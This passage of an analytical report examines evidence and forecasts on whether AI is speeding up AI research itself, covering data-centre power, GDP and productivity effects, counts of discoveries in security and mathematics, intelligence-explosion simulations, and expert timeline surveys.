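Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year), while computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year). Computing power per watt therefore rises by roughly 40 per cent a year, and the rest of the growth requires more electricity. Sites with large power connections and the necessary permits are hard to find, so Anthropic is spreading its expansion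 over five sites run by different developers.

Local voters have begun to make sites for data centres harder to find. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company that loses one vote can often build elsewhere, so for now the votes mainly cause delay. Each round of the investment loop already takes years, and longer searches for land and power would slow it further.

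### The effect on the US economy

The economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates how much building data centres has raised US output. Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to US output. In the Federal Reserve's large economic model, GDP is only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would have been without the boom. The accompanying rise in share prices also leads shareholders to spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

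Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds a similar pattern in official third-quarter data, with AI-related investment adding about as much to GDP growth as AI-related imports subtracted. Other estimates are much higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Slok's estimate is hard to reconcile with Furman's result unless it leaves out most of the imports. Furman's figure could also be too low, since he warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small effects.

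The boom also competes with other investment. Because the economy was already near full employment, extra demand pushes up interest rates, which makes building anything else more expensive. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent.

For the investment loop to run through the whole economy, AI has to make other companies more productive, so that they can afford more of it. None of these figures measures that effect. A country could raise its GDP for a while just by building data centres, even if nobody used them.

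There is little sign yet that AI has raised productivity much. Carollo and colleagues find that businesses are adopting AI quickly, but most use it only lightly or not at all. US productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more sceptical. Output per hour rose by about 2.5 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But total factor productivity, which leaves out growth due to more workers and machines, rose by only 0.07 per cent after adjusting for how intensively companies used them. Furman sees signs of a small gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

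Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest companies. Epoch AI suggests that their own use of AI may be one reason. But they also use enormous numbers of chips per employee, so revenue per employee overstates how productive their staff are.

### Why national accounts would react late

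AI companies are still small compared with the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together have a revenue run rate of about $100 billion or more, around 0.3 per cent of US GDP, and part of it comes from customers abroad. Even a large change in how they do research could have too small an effect on output to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Accounting rules also leave out some of the change. Statisticians usually value a company's in-house research by what it costs, so if AI allowed Anthropic to find twice as many improvements with the same budget, the recorded investment would stay the same. Similarly, when a law firm pays $1 million for AI and saves $1 million on other services, GDP need not change. It rises only once the firm handles more cases, or once the people and money it no longer needs are used to produce something elsewhere.

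A better algorithm also has to reach customers in a new model, and other businesses have to reorganise their work around it. By then, a software loop could have gone through several rounds. Weak productivity figures are therefore evidence against a strong loop through the whole economy, but they provide little evidence about one inside a few companies.

### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

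Records of discoveries can show changes sooner. In August 2026, METR published *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), which looks for changes in the pace of public discoveries since about January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect some mistakes remain. They found a sharp acceleration in computer security, a smaller one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms.

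The security data are counts of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker might exploit. The table includes cURL, a program for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
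| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The low shares for Firefox and Microsoft could mean that people rarely mention AI in their reports, or that fear of AI has led them to search harder with older methods. Many of the additional flaws are minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. In a wider database, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers had used grew by 10 per cent. Attacks often come months after a disclosure, so the second figure may still rise.

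Mathematicians are writing more papers. The number of new combinatorics papers on the field's main public archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* found in June that papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022.

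Lists of open problems give a better measure, though most are short. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 problems. People solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. By mid-August 2026, three more had been solved, counting one that is only half solved, and AI had contributed to two of them. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more solutions in that period would be about 11 per cent. AI also helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which is on a list that the mathematician Stephen Smale drew up in 1998. A much longer list, of problems posed by Paul Erdős, seems to show a clear acceleration, but the dates of many older solutions are unreliable.

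For algorithms, Cunningham and Rush examined seven records of progress.

- The chess program Stockfish gained about 50 Elo points a year from 2013 to 2026, with no sign of acceleration. Its developers credit a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster.
- Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent faster in its releases from 2022 to 2025.
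- In a contest to train an image-recognition model quickly, an AI system cut the record time by about 23 per cent, which is not unusually large by the contest's past standards.
- In the NanoGPT contest, AI had contributed to five improvements, but they made up a fairly small share of total progress.

The other three records, for text compression, a library of optimisation problems and the theory of matrix multiplication, show no acceleration either.

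This is puzzling because the software loop depends on better algorithms, and AI systems have done well in many separate optimisation tests. Money may explain part of the difference. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody has spent anything comparable on Stockfish. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. Anthropic limited its public model Fable 5's ability to help develop leading AI models, which may have slowed outsiders further. The public record is therefore weak evidence about progress inside AI companies, but it does not support the idea that algorithms in general are improving faster.

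### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics advanced quickly after the METR study. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by August people had solved only one in 26 years. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which Carollo and colleagues already mention as an example of AI speeding up research. In November, Anthropic used Claude to prove a third, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

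The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, though no person could have read all of it in that time. When checking is this fast, an AI can discard bad ideas without asking a person, and developers can use correct proofs as rewards in reinforcement learning.

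Most other fields lack such a check. If an AI designed a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors would still need years to test whether it was safe and effective in patients. A new method for training AI falls in between, because a computer can score the result, but a convincing test may require a large and expensive training run.

Easy checking does not guarantee faster progress, though. Stockfish's developers can also test changes automatically, yet the chess program has not improved any faster. This may be because few large gains are left after years of tuning, or because nobody has used enough AI agents on the problem. If the first explanation is right, AI could accelerate mathematics and still bring little improvement to algorithms that people have worked on for years.

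## Simulations and forecasts

People still directed most AI research in the period this evidence covers. To predict what will happen once AI directs it, forecasters run simulations, extend recent trends or ask informed people to estimate probabilities. Many of the forecasts draw on the same few measurements, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### After AI takes over research

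Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates an AI company that has just automated all its research. Thirty AI researchers replace each human researcher, and each is as capable as the human but thinks 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips, so its models can improve only through software, which here includes data, training methods and better ways of using a finished model. The company never pauses to let people catch up or to check that a new model is safe.

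The result depends mainly on three inputs:

- **Initial speed-up.** As soon as AI takes over, software improves 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research.** The value of r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the limits of software.** Training could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient, which is worth 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

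Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement that helps as much as having twice as many AI researchers. With the median speed-up, the first doubling after the takeover takes 11 days. If r starts at 1.2, the next doubling takes about 3 per cent less time. But r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. In the median case, progress therefore speeds up and then slows down.

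Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges.

| Years of AI progress at the recent pace | Forethought's simulation | If the initial pace simply continued |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The last column comes from a simple calculation that leaves out the feedback and the limits. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so without more chips, software must improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. In the simulation, every doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 is equally likely, which gives a 60 per cent chance that the speed-up exceeds six.

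The one-year probabilities are almost the same in both columns. They mostly reflect the assumed initial speed-up, because runs in which progress later slows down roughly balance those in which it accelerates. Feedback matters much more for the four-month results, because even the largest assumed initial speed-up would not produce ten years of progress in four months unless the pace kept rising.

All three inputs are largely guesses. Five AI researchers estimated on average that the initial speed-up would make AI progress as a whole 5 times faster, but their answers about separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 14 times. A growth model gives 15 times for software alone, combining a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers with a factor of 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker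 AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

Forethought starts its estimate of r from the historical estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raises it to about 4 and then lowers it to 1.2, in five steps based mostly on judgement. The distance to the limits is the most uncertain input. It depends partly on how much an AI could gain from better learning material than people have, which Forethought estimates at between 3-fold and 300-fold.

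Forethought warns of "garbage in, garbage out" and thinks readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. It is more confident in the rougher conclusion that, over a full year, progress could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI.

Adding time to retrain models barely changes the probabilities. If AI instead takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, but that version also assumes higher returns and more distant limits. Every version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and experimental compute. If that elasticity is close to zero, as one of the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu suggests, even 900 times as much research labour would add very little.

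METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some evidence about the initial speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone already makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If they are right, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast under Forethought's equal split, so a speed-up of only 2 after full automation looks too low. But 7 per cent of the simulated cases start below 2.4, so removing them would not change the results much.

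### When automation might arrive

Forethought's simulation begins with full automation, so it can't predict when that will happen. Davidson had tried to predict the date in 2023 with a model based on compute. The model used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. It then divided research on software and chips into many tasks, which AI took over gradually as effective compute grew. Each task that AI took over sped up research, so AI could take over the next one sooner.

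Davidson's 2023 model projects that AGI will arrive in 2040 under his original inputs. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with newer data, the 2023 model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence within a year. Its own model has three stages:

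1. AI becomes an "automated coder". At this point a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The 2025 version estimated the date by extending METR's task time horizons.
2. AI catches up in research taste, the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from them. It becomes a "superhuman AI researcher" when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.
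3. AI improves itself without human help. Progress accelerates on fixed chips if research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. Better coding no longer helps much, because experiments have to wait for chips.

The focus on research taste is the main difference between the AI Futures Project's model and Forethought's simulation, which measures progress by efficiency. Taste is the hardest part of research to measure, and the AI Futures Project describes many of its model's inputs as intuitive guesses.

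Some of those guesses strongly affect the forecast. The 2025 version has 33 inputs, and one of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this input can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has only eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons in this way. A model with fewer inputs is easier to check, but its date isn't more reliable if the model leaves out something important.

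In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. In its simplest form, the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra part doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The time left is then

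5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028. If AI already made coding four times as fast, the date would be September 2027. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, it would be early 2030.

The three forecasters also gave overall estimates for the automated coder, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they technically can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
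|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The two forecasts use the same model and most of the same evidence, but their 90 per cent dates are 40 years apart. The August version also simulates the training run needed before a software improvement can help, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely in its simulations.

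### The forecast of November 2026

After METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

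| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Rising effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |

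These dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent. The methods rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work, so an error in that evidence could shift most of the dates in the same direction.

The earliest date comes from an unusual use of the model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up and looked at what happened next. This is a sensible way to update a sound model, but such an unlikely outcome is also a reason to doubt the model or METR's estimate. If the futures must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because research in those futures accelerates more slowly.

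The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusions. They also warned that they wrote the update quickly and that it might contain errors.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions. The 2025 version of the model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than they had previously expected, mostly because of a change in how they modelled automated research, not new evidence. Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August.

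The group has also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. By November, however, METR's estimate put the AI-driven speed-up of research five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may therefore have expected too much progress overall while underestimating how soon AI would speed up research.

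### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the software loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more people or chips, rather than predicting a date. In September 2026 they put numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1: r, the effect of capability on research effort, and the effect of efficiency on capability.

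Across the models in Epoch AI's data, 1 per cent more training compute goes with a score about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 per cent better algorithms have the same effect. With r at their estimate of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by more than 1 per cent. A full point therefore has to raise it by more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.065).

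Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. The two models are 16 points apart. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplied their productivity by 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, a gain of 9 per cent. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

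Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because staff may have overestimated their speed-up and research effort also includes experimental compute. The comparison is also rough because the staff polled were using Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The threshold itself depends on r. If research effort triples every year, different estimates of algorithmic progress lead to very different thresholds.

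| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, 9 per cent would already be enough. The paper's conclusion that the loop is currently too weak therefore holds only if algorithms improve much more slowly than that.

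The effect of capability on research effort is still the most important unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on it. The effect also varies. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was no use for writing research code. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the current effect. For example, if the effect of a point had climbed steadily from 3 to 15 per cent, the average would be 9 per cent and the loop would be at the threshold now.

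Evidence since September suggests that each ECI point has recently been adding more to research than earlier points did, but it doesn't measure the increase well. Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's assessment that there must have been such an increase, and one of their forecasts simply extends it. But even the tenfold researcher uplift that Cotra infers from the same assessment averages no more than about 8 per cent per ECI point over the past year. A company could learn more by measuring how much each of its last few models added to research than by averaging over a longer period.

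The calibration also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does. This would be too optimistic if many algorithms work well only in ever larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such algorithms weaken the loop but thinks the effect is probably small. Suppose a method saves little compute in a small training run and three quarters of it in a large one. Someone who compares today's methods with those of ten years ago, using today's huge training runs, credits the method with the whole saving. Someone who measures progress every few months compares runs of similar size, so growth in scale inflates the result only slightly. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

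### What experts and researchers expect

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress three times as fast.

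The median expert gave 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought an acceleration was most likely to come from post-training methods and unlikely to come from faster growth in physical compute.

METR also asked the experts and superforecasters how their answers would change if AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects that take a month. The experts' estimate barely changed, to 20.5 per cent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent, which would remove most of the disagreement between the two groups. Seeing AI outperform people at day-long research tasks would have given them little new information, because many already expected it. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

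With so few participants, one or two people could have changed the medians considerably. Some participants also seem to have misunderstood the definition of a threefold acceleration. The survey is most useful as a record of what informed people expected before companies widely used AI agents in research. METR later measured a doubling at Anthropic, which is still short of the threefold pace in the question but came much sooner than many forecasters had expected.

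*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a separate Forecasting Research Institute survey, found less disagreement. Experts and superforecasters mostly expected similar progress, and where they differed, experts usually expected more. The median expert predicted that the world's largest data centres would have 92 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 86. The expert forecast implies growth of about 17 per cent a year from 2024, so neither group seems to have expected explosive growth through the investment loop by then.

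*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

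Most interviewees expected AI to become very good at coding first and then take over more and more of the research, but they disagreed about what would follow. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Company researchers see new models earlier and know how their colleagues use them, which could explain the difference, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join such companies. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

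The sample probably overstates how worried AI researchers are in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had written about self-improving AI or because another participant recommended them, and only one in seven agreed to take part. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems to themselves. If they are right, outside forecasters will have less evidence to work with.

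In one of the boldest forecasts, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance in May 2026 that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His forecast does not address whether this automation would speed up AI progress.

In November, Cotra went further, writing that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration that METR measured compounds. Mowshowitz made a similar extrapolation from the same assessment, so the two are not independent evidence.

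Cotra had not seen the redacted parts of METR's report. Her forecast also depends on the acceleration compounding, which a single year of faster progress can't establish.
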